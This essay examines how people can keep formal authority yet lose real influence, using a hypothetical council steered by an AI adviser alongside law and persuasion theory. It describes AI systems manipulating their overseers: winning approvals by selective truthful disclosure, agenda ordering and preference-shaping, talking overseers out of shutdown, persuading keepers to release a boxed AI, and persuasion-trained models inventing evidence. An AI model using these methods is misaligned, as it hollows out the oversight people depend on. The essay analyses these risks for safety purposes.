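# Manipulated consent and nominal human control: how people can keep the decision and lose the power behind it

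## What it means to hold a decision and what it means to determine it

Manipulated consent is agreement produced by manipulation rather than force. Nominal human control is broader: people keep the recognised right to decide something, but their own wishes and judgement no longer affect how it turns out. Political philosophers have long discussed how one party can hold power over another by shaping what the other believes and wants. This has become a practical question in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, because people now take advice from AI systems about many of their decisions, including some about how much to hand over to AI.

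Suppose a city council owns the local water system. For a year, the councillors have relied on an AI adviser to write their briefings, draft the options for each meeting and answer their questions. They then vote on whether to let a second AI, the operator, run the system. It would control the pumps and plan the repairs. The council has the legal power to make the contract, and nobody threatens or bribes a councillor. Every member is free to vote no, and all of them vote yes.

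The minutes of the meeting aren't enough to establish whether the council controlled that decision. Perhaps the adviser reported the costs and failure rates accurately, and a council that cared more about public jobs, or less about water bills, would have read the same briefings and voted the other way. Or perhaps the adviser chose what to report each week in a way that would have led the council to the same vote whatever it had cared about when the year began. A lawyer who checked the council's powers and procedure would find no difference between these cases. To tell them apart, we would have to know what would have happened if the councillors had wanted something else. We might also need to know how the adviser went about its work, and whether the result was good for the people who drink the water.

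A milder version of this has already happened. In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance to stop the city charging residents for the replacement of stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it, Ramiro Rosário, had asked ChatGPT to write the text. The Independent reported that he put it before his 35 colleagues without changing it or telling them where it came from. According to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024), his instruction to the chatbot ran to 289 characters and the vote was unanimous. A human chose the aim, and the other councillors had the finished text in front of them, but their colleague withheld one fact, its authorship. Rosário said afterwards that the proposal would not have reached a vote if he had disclosed this. The other councillors' views on laws written by machines therefore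 had no chance to affect the result.

### The basic terms

Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, regardless of what determines the decision. The council has formal authority over the water system, and the adviser has none.

Effective influence is the degree to which a person's own wishes and judgement make a difference to what happens. It varies from one matter to another, and getting what one wanted does not prove that one had it. A councillor who favoured the AI operator all along, and would have got it regardless, was lucky rather than influential. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, makes the same distinction in a mathematical model of advice, arguing that a measure of power should track how much a person can change outcomes and ignore how good the available outcomes already are.

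Nominal control is formal authority without effective influence. A council has nominal control if it holds the vote but nothing its members want or think affects the result.

A foregone conclusion is a choice that would come out the same way whatever the chooser had wanted beforehand. Let *w* be what the councillors wanted before the adviser began its work, and let *V*(*w*) be their vote a year later. The vote is a foregone conclusion if *V*(*w*) is the same for every *w* that such a council might realistically have had. On the day of the vote, the councillors want the operator and vote for it, even if the adviser changed their wishes during the year. The test can detect that change because it compares the vote with what they wanted a year earlier.

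A decision can be a foregone conclusion without anyone having done anything wrong. If the old pumps were about to fail and the AI operator was the only bidder, a council of any party would have signed, and no adviser would have needed to steer it. The councillors' prior wishes made no difference, but their judgement still had some effect, because they would have voted differently given evidence that the pumps were sound.

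Disempowerment is the loss of effective influence over outcomes, whether or not formal authority is lost too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how this might happen through many separate acts of delegation, each of them reasonable. If the institutions through which people challenge and revise decisions weakened along the way, "formal authority could persist while effective influence disappeared". The paper adds that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people can keep influence over a system without supervising its every action. They do need some practical means of changing its objectives, contesting what it does and replacing it.

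That qualification separates two questions that the water vote example combines: whether the council determined the vote, and whether it can still determine what happens to the water afterwards. A council might make up its own mind and then sign a contract it can never leave. Another might follow its adviser into the deal without any real say, but keep a clause that lets it cancel within the month. Only the first council has lost its water system for good, although the second had less influence over its own decision.

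Other writers use the word differently. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes between domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, incapacitation, in which people lose the capacity to build good lives, and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the shape of civilisation. In a footnote that draws on the political theorist Steven Lukes, Bales raises the possibility closest to the council's case, that AI systems might direct civilisation indirectly by shaping human beliefs and preferences. He does not count this as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues. Whether it amounts to a loss of effective influence depends on whether a person's own wishes are the ones from before the shaping or the ones from after it, and much of the disagreement about manipulated consent stems from that question.

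### Three ways to steer a choice

An adviser with no authority can steer a decision by changing what people believe, what they care about, or which options they consider. For example, it can mislead a council by reporting every leak under public management and leaving out the operator's failures elsewhere. Over a year, it can shift the council's attachment from public ownership to low bills. It can also keep the repair plan that most councillors would have preferred off the agenda.

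*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division in its study of conversations with the AI assistant Claude. It calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, value judgements are not authentically the person's own, or actions do not fit the person's values. The example is a resident deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. Through conversations with an assistant, the resident might come to believe, wrongly, that the forest is degraded scrubland. Or the resident might know the forest's true condition but give in to pressure to rank economic need above it. In the third case, the resident understands the forest's condition and values it but is short of time and asks the assistant to draft a public comment, which then misstates the resident's position.

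The first two variants work through beliefs and wants. In the third, the resident had a suitable option but the assistant carried it out badly, which is a different failure from a missing option. A council that lets its adviser draft the motions is exposed to both failures. Sharma and colleagues also say that deferring to someone is disempowering only if it leads to one of the three distortions. By that standard, we can't judge whether a year of taking advice was disempowering until we know whether it led to any of them.

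### Keeping humans in control as a goal for AI

Alignment research, a part of AI safety, tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. In its hardest version, developers would have to state everything people value, precisely enough for a very capable machine to act on it. Many researchers have looked for a more modest goal, usually that humans should not lose control. They reason that people who can still correct a flawed system do not have to get it right the first time.

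The technical term for what this requires is corrigibility, an AI's disposition to let its overseers correct it or shut it down without manipulating them to prevent it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents it as an alternative to encoding all of human morality. Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, interpreted the idea broadly, so that AI should also help people stay informed, make better decisions and "remain in effective control" of their resources. He argued that an AI need not be perfectly corrigible, because a roughly corrigible one would help its overseers find and repair its remaining faults. Potham and Harms (2025) go further and propose that an AI's overriding objective should be to keep certain designated people able to guide and correct it.

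In practice, human control often means that an AI must ask permission. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that an AI agent could explain its plans and seek the user's approval before any consequential step, such as an expensive purchase. This is sensible, but what the AI says affects whether it gets approval. Suppose an AI follows one firm rule, to take no major step without human approval, and is pursuing a plan that needs the council's agreement. Approval is then one more condition for the plan to meet. If the council says no, the AI can abandon the plan or spend a year persuading the council to agree. Both courses comply with the rule, but in the second the AI meets only the letter of it, by managing the people whose approval it needs.

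An AI might avoid shutdown by disabling its off switch. It might also leave the switch working and talk its overseers out of wanting to use it, as *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (Byrnes, 2026) points out. *Human Control* (Carey, 2023) counts a user as in control of a system only if the system fully follows the user's instructions and does not inappropriately influence the user's decision to disengage. An engineer can test the first condition by giving instructions and watching what happens, but testing the second requires deciding which kinds of influence are inappropriate.

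*What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (Carlsmith, 2025) defines safety as avoiding a loss of control, which requires far less than perfect agreement between AI and human values. It lists ways AI systems might seek power, including resisting correction, ignoring instructions, escaping from their operating environment and manipulating their users or designers. In the paper's terms, an AI has "gone rogue" if it behaves in such ways and neither its user nor its designer intended it to. Control is lost when AIs go rogue on such a scale, with humans and better-behaved AIs failing to correct it, that rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and humans end up sidelined or dead.

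Carlsmith does not count a voluntary transfer of power as a loss of control, even if people hand over the running of their civilisation and are wrong to do so. He uses "voluntary" to mean that nobody manipulated or coerced them. The water vote is a small example of such a transfer. If the councillors agreed voluntarily, they did not lose control in this sense, however foolish the contract. If the adviser manipulated them to gain power for AI systems, and no human intended it to, then the adviser had gone rogue and the handover was part of a loss of control. The vote looks identical in both cases. The company that sells the operator might also have built the adviser to win the contract. A human would then have intended the manipulation, so the adviser would not have gone rogue by this definition, but the councillors would be in the same position as if it had.

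Carlsmith acknowledges that the line between manipulating people and persuading them can be hard to draw. He argues that preventing the flagrant cases goes a long way, and that borderline cases will often matter less because they are less clearly bad. He allows that some borderline cases could have very high stakes. For those, people would have to decide in advance which kinds of persuasion count as manipulative, or build AI systems that can work it out as people would on reflection. This is a fair answer where the danger is violence or open fraud. It helps less with the council, whose adviser may have done nothing flagrant all year.

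Official definitions do not settle the matter either. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research reviewed how governments and researchers define loss of control and found no consensus. They left human disempowerment out of their classification because it is so uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term "loss of control" for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way back, and it covers damage to people's ability to make informed choices under a separate heading. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as summarised by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also has developers assess loss of control and harmful manipulation as separate risks. In the council's case, manipulation could be the means by which control is lost.

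*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) comes closer because it includes the possibility that people could also lose control gradually, as AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes the extreme version, in which people understand the world largely through networks of AI systems. Throughout such a society, AI systems would normally hold the position that the adviser holds in the council chamber.

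### Four views of control and manipulation

There are four competing views of what the council would have needed to be in control of its decision. The first is that control means holding the formal decision, so the council was in control if it had the right to decide, followed fair rules and could have refused. The second is that control means that people's wishes change the outcome, so the council was in control only to the extent that different wishes would have led to a different vote. The third is that manipulation depends on how the adviser influenced the councillors, whether by informing them and reasoning with them or by some other means. The fourth is that nobody can define manipulation without a view of people's interests, because the difference between good advice and manipulation depends partly on what is good for the people who receive it.

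## The case for judging control by who formally decides

If control means holding the formal decision, the council controlled its vote on the water system even if the adviser's briefings were slanted. Courts, companies and parliaments have reasons for routinely using a similar definition, though this result may seem enough to reject it.

An outsider can check who had the authority to make a decision. A judge can learn from the statute book and the minutes whether the council had the power to sign and whether enough members were present. To learn how the councillors would have voted if they had wanted something else a year earlier, the judge would have to work out how that year would have gone. Honest judges could disagree about the answer, and anyone who lost a vote would have a motive to take the question to court.

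The formal test also settles who is accountable for the result. If the operator lets the reservoirs run dry, residents know whom to vote out, and a councillor can't blame the software. Thomas Hobbes similarly argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that counsel, unlike a command, can't bind the person who receives it, so a ruler who asks for advice can't fairly complain about the adviser who gives it. People have always made decisions on the advice of others who knew more than they did. If relying on a doctor or a lawyer meant losing control, hardly anyone would ever have controlled their own medical treatment or lawsuit.

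### The argument from paternalism

Paternalism is overruling people for their own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), the classic case against it, John Stuart Mill allowed that others may offer a person reasons, and even press them on him, but held that he remains the final judge. Mill also thought that when the public interferes in someone's private conduct, it will probably do so wrongly.

If an official could annul a council's vote on the ground that the members' wishes were not really their own, the official would need a standard for whose influence counts and how much is too much. Parents, parties, newspapers and advertisers all shape what councillors want, and nobody annuls votes because of that. The official would also probably find manipulation most often in votes he disliked.

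Giving a machine the power to judge whether a decision is authentic would be worse. Suppose engineers built the water operator to obey only instructions that express the council's authentic wishes. If the council ordered it to shut down, it could conclude that a newspaper campaign had misled the members and keep running. An AI that accepts a shutdown order from whoever has the authority to give it, whatever it thinks of their reasons, could not refuse on those grounds. Anyone who wants AI systems to be corrigible therefore has a practical reason to care about formal authority.

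Mill's argument protects the council's vote less than it seems to. He was defending conduct that mainly affects the person who chooses, and the councillors were choosing for a whole city. He also denied that people can validly sell themselves into slavery, because they would be giving up the freedom that justified leaving the choice to them. The same reasoning counts against a contract that the council can never leave. Someone who objects to overruling the chooser can also still support restricting the adviser. A state can punish a fraudster without telling the victim how to spend money, and the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques.

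### Oracles and boxes

In AI safety, the formal view appears in the idea of an oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. Oracles are one form of what researchers call boxing, which means restricting what a system can reach instead of trying to perfect its goals. A boxed AI advising a water utility could recommend a valve setting but couldn't turn the valve. If it had bad goals and recommended something dangerous, an engineer could ignore the recommendation.

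The best-known treatment is more cautious than this. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) reviews methods of controlling an oracle and concludes that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. One danger is that the oracle could talk its keepers into letting it out. In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, tried a version of this by playing a boxed AI in separate text conversations with two people who had said they would not release it. Both released it. He never published the conversations, and two games between humans are weak evidence about machines. Still, each gatekeeper held the formal decision throughout and could have refused, so by the formal test each controlled the release.

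Later designs tried to remove the oracle's reason to persuade anyone. In *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed erasing some randomly chosen answers before anyone could read them, and scoring the oracle only on those answers by comparing them with what later happened. Because nobody has read the scored answers, the oracle gains nothing by choosing its words for their effect on a reader. The method suits predictions that events will confirm or refute, but is harder to apply to a question such as whether a city should hand over its waterworks. It would be unnecessary if the reader's freedom to ignore an answer were protection enough, but Oberman argues that this freedom covers only a single exchange and that safety has to last through a whole relationship.

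The box still has some value because it puts a person between the recommendation and the valve, and gives colleagues a chance to read the message before anyone acts on it.

### Human decision-makers in European law

EU lawmakers have applied the same idea to automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it.

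On a literal reading, Article 22 covers a bank whose software rejects loan applications by itself, but not a bank where the same software recommends rejection and a clerk signs each letter without reading the file. Applicants fare the same at both. In 2018, European data protection authorities tried to close this gap by issuing guidance that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture".

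Article 22 may change. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected in March that a European Commission proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In April the presidency of the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, circulated a compromise that would keep the prohibition but make clear that an automated decision can count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, 2026). White (2026), in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported in October that the governments had agreed a position on the wider package and would now negotiate with the European Parliament.

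Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A clerk who signs everything unread might satisfy a literal reading of Article 22 of the GDPR, but Article 14 requires conditions under which the clerk could realistically refuse.

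It does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers moved the dates partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

The listed fields include safety components in the water supply. The AI operator in the council's story could therefore fall under Article 14, and the engineers at the pumps would then be entitled to a system they could override. The adviser probably would not fall under Article 14, because it only writes briefings for elected members.

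### When the score is the decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on how much a person's formal approval of a decision counts. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, treating the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It argued that Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply to it, because it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision.

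The Court disagreed, holding in case C-634/21 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The judges reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the agency would not have to give an explanation and the lender would be unable to.

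The lender kept its formal authority after this ruling and could still lend to anyone it liked. But to establish who had decided for the purposes of Article 22, the Court looked at what determined the outcome rather than treating that authority as decisive. The formal view was supposed to make that inquiry unnecessary.

Defenders of the formal view can fairly object that "strongly" is vague. A doctor who follows an accurate blood test in almost every case also draws strongly on it, but few people would say the laboratory decides the treatment. The ruling brings back the disputed judgement about how much influence is too much. But judges already apply standards without exact thresholds, such as reasonable care, and a precise rule is of little use if a bank can satisfy it by hiring someone to sign letters.

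### Whether human overseers can do the job

A harder objection is that even overseers who try to use their authority tend to use it badly. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found little evidence that any of these approaches protects people from bad algorithms.

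The research Green reviews shows that overseers sometimes trust algorithms too much and sometimes override them wrongly. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override the recommendations of risk assessment tools, typically to detain defendants the tool would have released, and often more readily if the defendant is Black. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. Green thinks the task itself is partly to blame, since agencies ask their staff to catch the mistakes of an algorithm chosen because it predicts better than they do.

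He also argues that a human in the loop makes it easier to adopt a bad system and harder to blame the people who chose it. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, though he had said that the technology was wrong 96% of the time. This undercuts the claim that formal authority puts responsibility in the right place, because the blame can fall on whoever was using the system.

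Courts have relied on human discretion too. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because consulting the scores is pointless if they may never change a sentence. The court's reasoning is also a problem for the formal view, because the court considered what the trial judge would have done without the score, rather than relying only on the fact that a human had passed sentence.

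Some of the best answers to Green use evidence he reports himself. Staff at a child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. People also work better with an algorithm if they have to record a preliminary decision before they see its suggestion. Green accepts that oversight could improve, but says that how much is an open empirical question. A defender can add that an overseer who catches one error in five is better than no overseer. That holds if the agency would have used the algorithm anyway. Green replies that agencies often adopt an algorithm because of the promise of oversight, so the fair comparison may be with an agency that never adopted one.

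There are also good reasons to keep a human decision-maker besides catching errors. Some decisions call for ethical judgement about a particular case, and a person facing prison or the loss of a child may reasonably want a human being to hear them out and answer for the result. A clerk who never opens the file satisfies neither need.

Green would require an agency to justify each algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then to win public review and approval. This moves the formal decision from a clerk judging single cases to a democratic body judging the whole system. It would probably stop some bad purchases. But the council's vote on the water operator was also a democratic approval given in advance, and the adviser wrote the justification. Overseers in Green's evidence misjudged the tools' output even though it was not chosen for its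 effect on them. A council whose adviser does choose its words for their effect on the council is in a weaker position.

### What formal authority is still good for

A defender of the formal view has to concede that formal authority is not sufficient for control. Judging only by who formally decides gives the same result for a well-advised council and a steered one, or for a conscientious loan officer and a clerk who signs letters without reading them.

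It is less obvious that formal authority is necessary for control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and reliably achieve them. On their account, humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. The adviser, for example, has great influence but no formal authority.

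Influence of that kind lasts only as long as someone else allows it. If the operator consults the councillors only out of habit, it can stop consulting them. But councillors with a legal right to cancel the contract can use it when they change their minds or discover that last year's briefings were false. So people may not need formal authority to have influence today, but they do need it to insist on having influence.

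The formal view also works better for refusals than for permissions. An AI system could treat any authorised order to stop as final, without asking how the people who gave it came to want it. Stopping can do harm, for example when the system runs a city's pumps, but under this rule the AI cannot use doubts about the order's origin as a pretext for carrying on. It does not follow that formal permission should be enough for the AI to proceed, particularly if the AI influenced the decision to give it.

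Contract law gives weight both to a signature and to how someone obtained it. An agreement won by fraud is usually voidable, so it stands until the deceived party chooses to cancel it. No official decides for the victim what the victim really wanted. Under the same rule, the council's vote would stand, but the members could undo it once they learned what the adviser had done. The rule would not help if the adviser had also changed what the members wanted, because they could then learn everything and still see no reason to undo the vote.

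## How a free and valid choice can be settled in advance

An adviser could often get the council's vote without fraud by choosing which facts the councillors learn, arranging the options they vote on, or changing what they care about. Economists have worked out how far a truthful speaker can move a rational listener, and political scientists have done similar work on how far setting the order of votes can change the result. The effect of changing what people care about is harder to calculate.

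### Choosing what the listener finds out

The standard model of truthful persuasion is from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A judge has to convict or acquit a defendant. She considers convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both start out thinking guilt is 30% likely. The prosecutor designs the investigation, including which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires him to report the full result, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation and why.

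If 30 of 100 such defendants are guilty and the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits them all. If he runs a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30 guilty ones. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a set of lecture notes, uses two bins marked "convict" and "acquit" to show how he can do better. The guilty start in the "convict" bin and the innocent in the "acquit" bin. If ten innocent people are moved across, the "convict" bin holds 40 people, and the judge still convicts them all because each is 75% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor can keep adding innocent people until the bin holds 30 guilty and 30 innocent. Each is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, and if he added one more innocent person, the judge would acquit the whole bin.

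The best investigation for the prosecutor is therefore one that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. The judge convicts 60 people out of 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty. The investigation doesn't make her more accurate. She rightly acquits 40 people and rightly convicts 30, so she is right 70 times, the same as if she had acquitted everyone.

The prosecutor can't win all 100 cases, because a rational listener's estimates after seeing the evidence must average out to her starting estimate. If the judge could predict that the evidence would raise her estimate on average, she ought to have raised it already. Here her estimate goes to 50% in 60 cases and to zero in the other 40, which averages to 30%. More generally, let *t* be the lowest estimate at which she convicts and *p* the share of defendants she convicts. The convicted defendants contribute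 at least *p* × *t* to the average, so *p* × *t* can't exceed 0.3. With *t* at 0.5, *p* can be at most 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the prosecutor couldn't do better by communicating with this judge in any other way, even if he could lie or withhold information.

The judge's standards still matter. If she insisted on 90% certainty, he could get at most 33 convictions. So she keeps some effective influence, and the verdict is not strictly a foregone conclusion.

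Suppose the councillors think it 30% likely that the AI operator would run the water system better than the present staff, and would approve it if that likelihood reached 50%. The adviser proposes a pilot in the city's newest district, where the pipes are sound. A good operator would certainly pass, and so would three in seven bad ones. The adviser reports the results in full. The council has a 60% chance of seeing a success and voting yes, and a councillor who checks the figures will find them accurate. The councillor would have to ask how often a bad operator would have passed the same pilot to see the problem.

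### When the ceiling is lower, and when it gives way

Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that a judge who is exactly 50% sure of a defendant's guilt gains from even a small amount of further evidence. Similarly, a council that hires its own engineer to inspect an old district is in a much better position than one that only rereads the adviser's report.

The prosecutor also has to know what the judge believes at the start. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who lacks this knowledge. The 60% investigation is risky for him. If the judge starts out thinking a defendant is 25% likely to be guilty, she will put a flagged defendant at only about 44% and acquit everybody. An unsure prosecutor would have to leave a margin by flagging fewer innocent people. An adviser that has answered the council's questions every week for a year needs less of a margin, because it has had time to learn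 what the council believes.

How much an adviser can gain also depends on the form of the decision. The prosecutor gains because the verdict flips at a threshold. If the council could instead hand over a share of the network in proportion to its confidence, an adviser trying to maximise that share would gain nothing on average, because good news in some cases would be balanced by bad news in others. Kamenica and Gentzkow find something similar for a lobbyist who funds research to influence a politician's choice of a point on a scale. The lobbyist does best with either a fully revealing study or no study, depending on how closely the lobbyist's aims match the politician's. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that this doesn't fit the slanted studies that industries seem to fund, and suggest that the intended audience may not be fully rational.

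However, the ceiling applies to each listener separately, so an adviser can exceed it with a council. Imagine three councillors with the same beliefs as before, each voting only on what the adviser privately tells them. Out of 100 possible situations, the operator is the better choice in 30, and the adviser recommends it to all three councillors. In 45 of the other 70, the adviser recommends the operator to only two councillors, varying which two so that each councillor hears 30 wrong recommendations. Each councillor then hears "yes" 60 times, and it is right half the time, as it was for the judge. But the motion passes by majority 75 times. The councillors could prevent this by sharing what the adviser told them, or by considering why their colleagues might be voting yes.

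Listeners also make mistakes that the model leaves out. *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, by Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, considers a listener who treats linked reports as independent. In its example, two states of the world are equally likely, and the sender wants the listener to be at least two-thirds confident of the wrong one. With a single report, the sender succeeds a third of the time. With ten reports, each correct 60% of the time, the sender can succeed two-thirds of the time by making all ten right in a third of cases, and six wrong and four right in the rest. Each report is as reliable as the listener believes, and only the correlation between them misleads. As the number of reports grows, the chance of success approaches certainty.

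Levy and colleagues call this a worst case, because their listener notices no connection between the reports and the sender can commit to the whole pattern beforehand. Still, fifty briefings from one adviser are about as closely linked as reports can be, and a councillor might well remember them as fifty separate pieces of evidence.

Frankness can serve the same purpose as selection. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a car salesman who tells some customers that a model isn't for them and so becomes more believable to the rest. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) repeats the courtroom example with language models. The prosecutor's candour about clearly innocent defendants leads the judge to trust the doubtful complaints as well. An adviser that had warned against several bad contracts would have earned the same trust. Frankness and selection differ from outright lying, which Wei, Desai and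 colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They trained models solely to raise a simulated juror's belief in guilt, and the models came to invent several pieces of evidence per case.

### Choosing the order of the votes

An adviser that decides what the council votes on can steer the result without changing anyone's beliefs or wishes. A lecture by Olken (2012), *Sometimes it Gets Complicated*, gives the classic case, with three voters and three options. In the council, the voters could be three equal blocs choosing between repairing the pumps under public management (A), hiring the AI operator (B) and sharing a system with the next city (C).

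- The first bloc ranks A over B over C.
- The second bloc ranks B over C over A.
- The third bloc ranks C over A over B.

Two of the three blocs prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences are circular, though no councillor's are. If the council votes on two options and then puts the winner against the remaining one, whichever option was left out of the first vote wins, so the order of the votes determines the result.

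| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |

An adviser that wants the operator to win only has to suggest that the council vote first between public repair and the sharing plan. The sharing plan wins that vote and then loses to the operator. Every councillor has voted honestly on accurate information, yet two-thirds of them prefer public repair to the operator.

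McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when a choice involves several issues at once, such as bills, jobs and repairs, a circle like the one among these three options can generally be expected to include virtually every possible policy. Some chain of majority votes then leads from almost any policy to almost any other. McKelvey adds that the chain can even end at a policy that everyone likes less than some other available one.

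The political scientist William Riker drew a broader conclusion in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions* (1980). If majority tastes often don't settle on any one option, then predicting what people will decide requires looking at their institutions as well as at what they want. Riker coined the word "heresthetic" for the art of arranging the alternatives that other people choose among. In a later book, which *An Intellectual Odyssey* quotes, he described the things a group might decide about as a "misty swamp" from which politicians form "the set of considered issues".

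### What protects a group from its agenda

Often one option beats every other in a straight vote. If people vote honestly, that option wins whatever the order of the votes, provided somebody puts it on the list. With three voters, three options and random preferences, a circle, in which every option loses to another, turns up only one time in eighteen, though it becomes much more likely as options multiply. Real preferences aren't random. If the councillors differ only over how much to spend, and each prefers sums closer to their own ideal, the middle councillor's ideal beats every other sum. Even where no such winner exists, Feld, Grofman and Miller find in *Limits on Agenda Control* that a group is much easier to move towards the centre of its members' views than away from it. They expect plausible agendas to produce outcomes near the centre. An adviser could probably steer the council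 to one of several moderate contracts more easily than to an extreme one.

Voters can also look ahead. If the adviser opens with A against C, the third bloc might see that a win for C leads to the operator, which it likes least, and vote for A instead. Public repair would then win. But an adviser that expected this could open with A against B. The councillors would foresee that A would lose to C in the second vote and that B would beat C, so they would treat the first vote as a choice between B and C, and the operator would still win.

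With more options, looking ahead helps more, at least if the adviser must publish its list of votes in advance. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, show that this protection largely disappears if the person setting the agenda can choose each proposal after seeing the last vote. In their example there are four policies. The agenda setter ranks them W, X, Y, Z, and Z is the present arrangement. One set of voters that fits the example ranks them like this:

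- Voter 1: Z, W, X, Y
- Voter 2: X, Y, Z, W
- Voter 3: Y, Z, W, X

All three voters would rather keep Z than move to W. If the setter has to fix the list of votes in advance, the best outcome she can get from voters who look ahead is X. But she gets W if she has three rounds and can choose each proposal as the voting proceeds.

Working backwards from the last round shows why. In that round she proposes her favourite among the policies that would beat whatever is then in place. If Z is in place, the result is Y; if Y is in place, the result is X; if X is in place, the result is W. By the same reasoning, with two rounds left Z leads to X and Y leads to W. So when she proposes Y in the first round, the voters know that accepting it will end in W and rejecting it in X. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so they accept. The same two then accept X and finally W.

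None of them has made a mistake. They would all be better off if they could commit to refusing every proposal, but voters 2 and 3 would break the agreement in the last round to get Y.

The result requires that, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer. If a compromise has no such alternative, the process can stop there, which benefits the voters. Ali and colleagues show that the condition almost always holds in the standard model when a decision has three or more separate dimensions, and that adding money to divide makes it hold where it otherwise would not. The setter therefore gains by bundling issues. Earlier work they cite found that her power shrinks a great deal if the group can reopen the question forever, so she also gains from a deadline.

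Above all, she needs to be the only one making proposals. In the procedure that *Propose or Vote* (2025) analyses, any member may propose. If only one member does, that proposal is adopted. If two do, the other members vote between the two proposals. If more than two do, a random draw picks which two proposals the group votes on. This prevents any single person from controlling the agenda, although it can still produce rather extreme results when the number of members is even.

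The water council's adviser has no formal right to propose anything. It sets the agenda because the councillors adopt the list it drafts. Any councillor could move a different motion, but after a year in which the adviser has written every motion, it is unclear whether anyone would. The adviser would benefit from a single contract that covers pumps, bills and jobs and must be voted on before the budget year ends.

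### Changing what people want

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), used the story to describe adaptive preferences, which are wants that change to fit what people can get. The fox stops wanting the grapes through a process he isn't aware of, "behind his back", unlike someone who deliberately trains himself to live simply. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster saw this as a reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

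Elster saw this as a problem for any theory that judges a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't have them, so his indifference is a poor justification for keeping them from him, even though nobody seems to wrong him by withholding something he doesn't want.

The same could happen to the council. Suppose the adviser leaves public repair off its list month after month, without ever arguing against it. At first a few members ask about it. Later they stop, and if a journalist asks, they say it never really suited the city.

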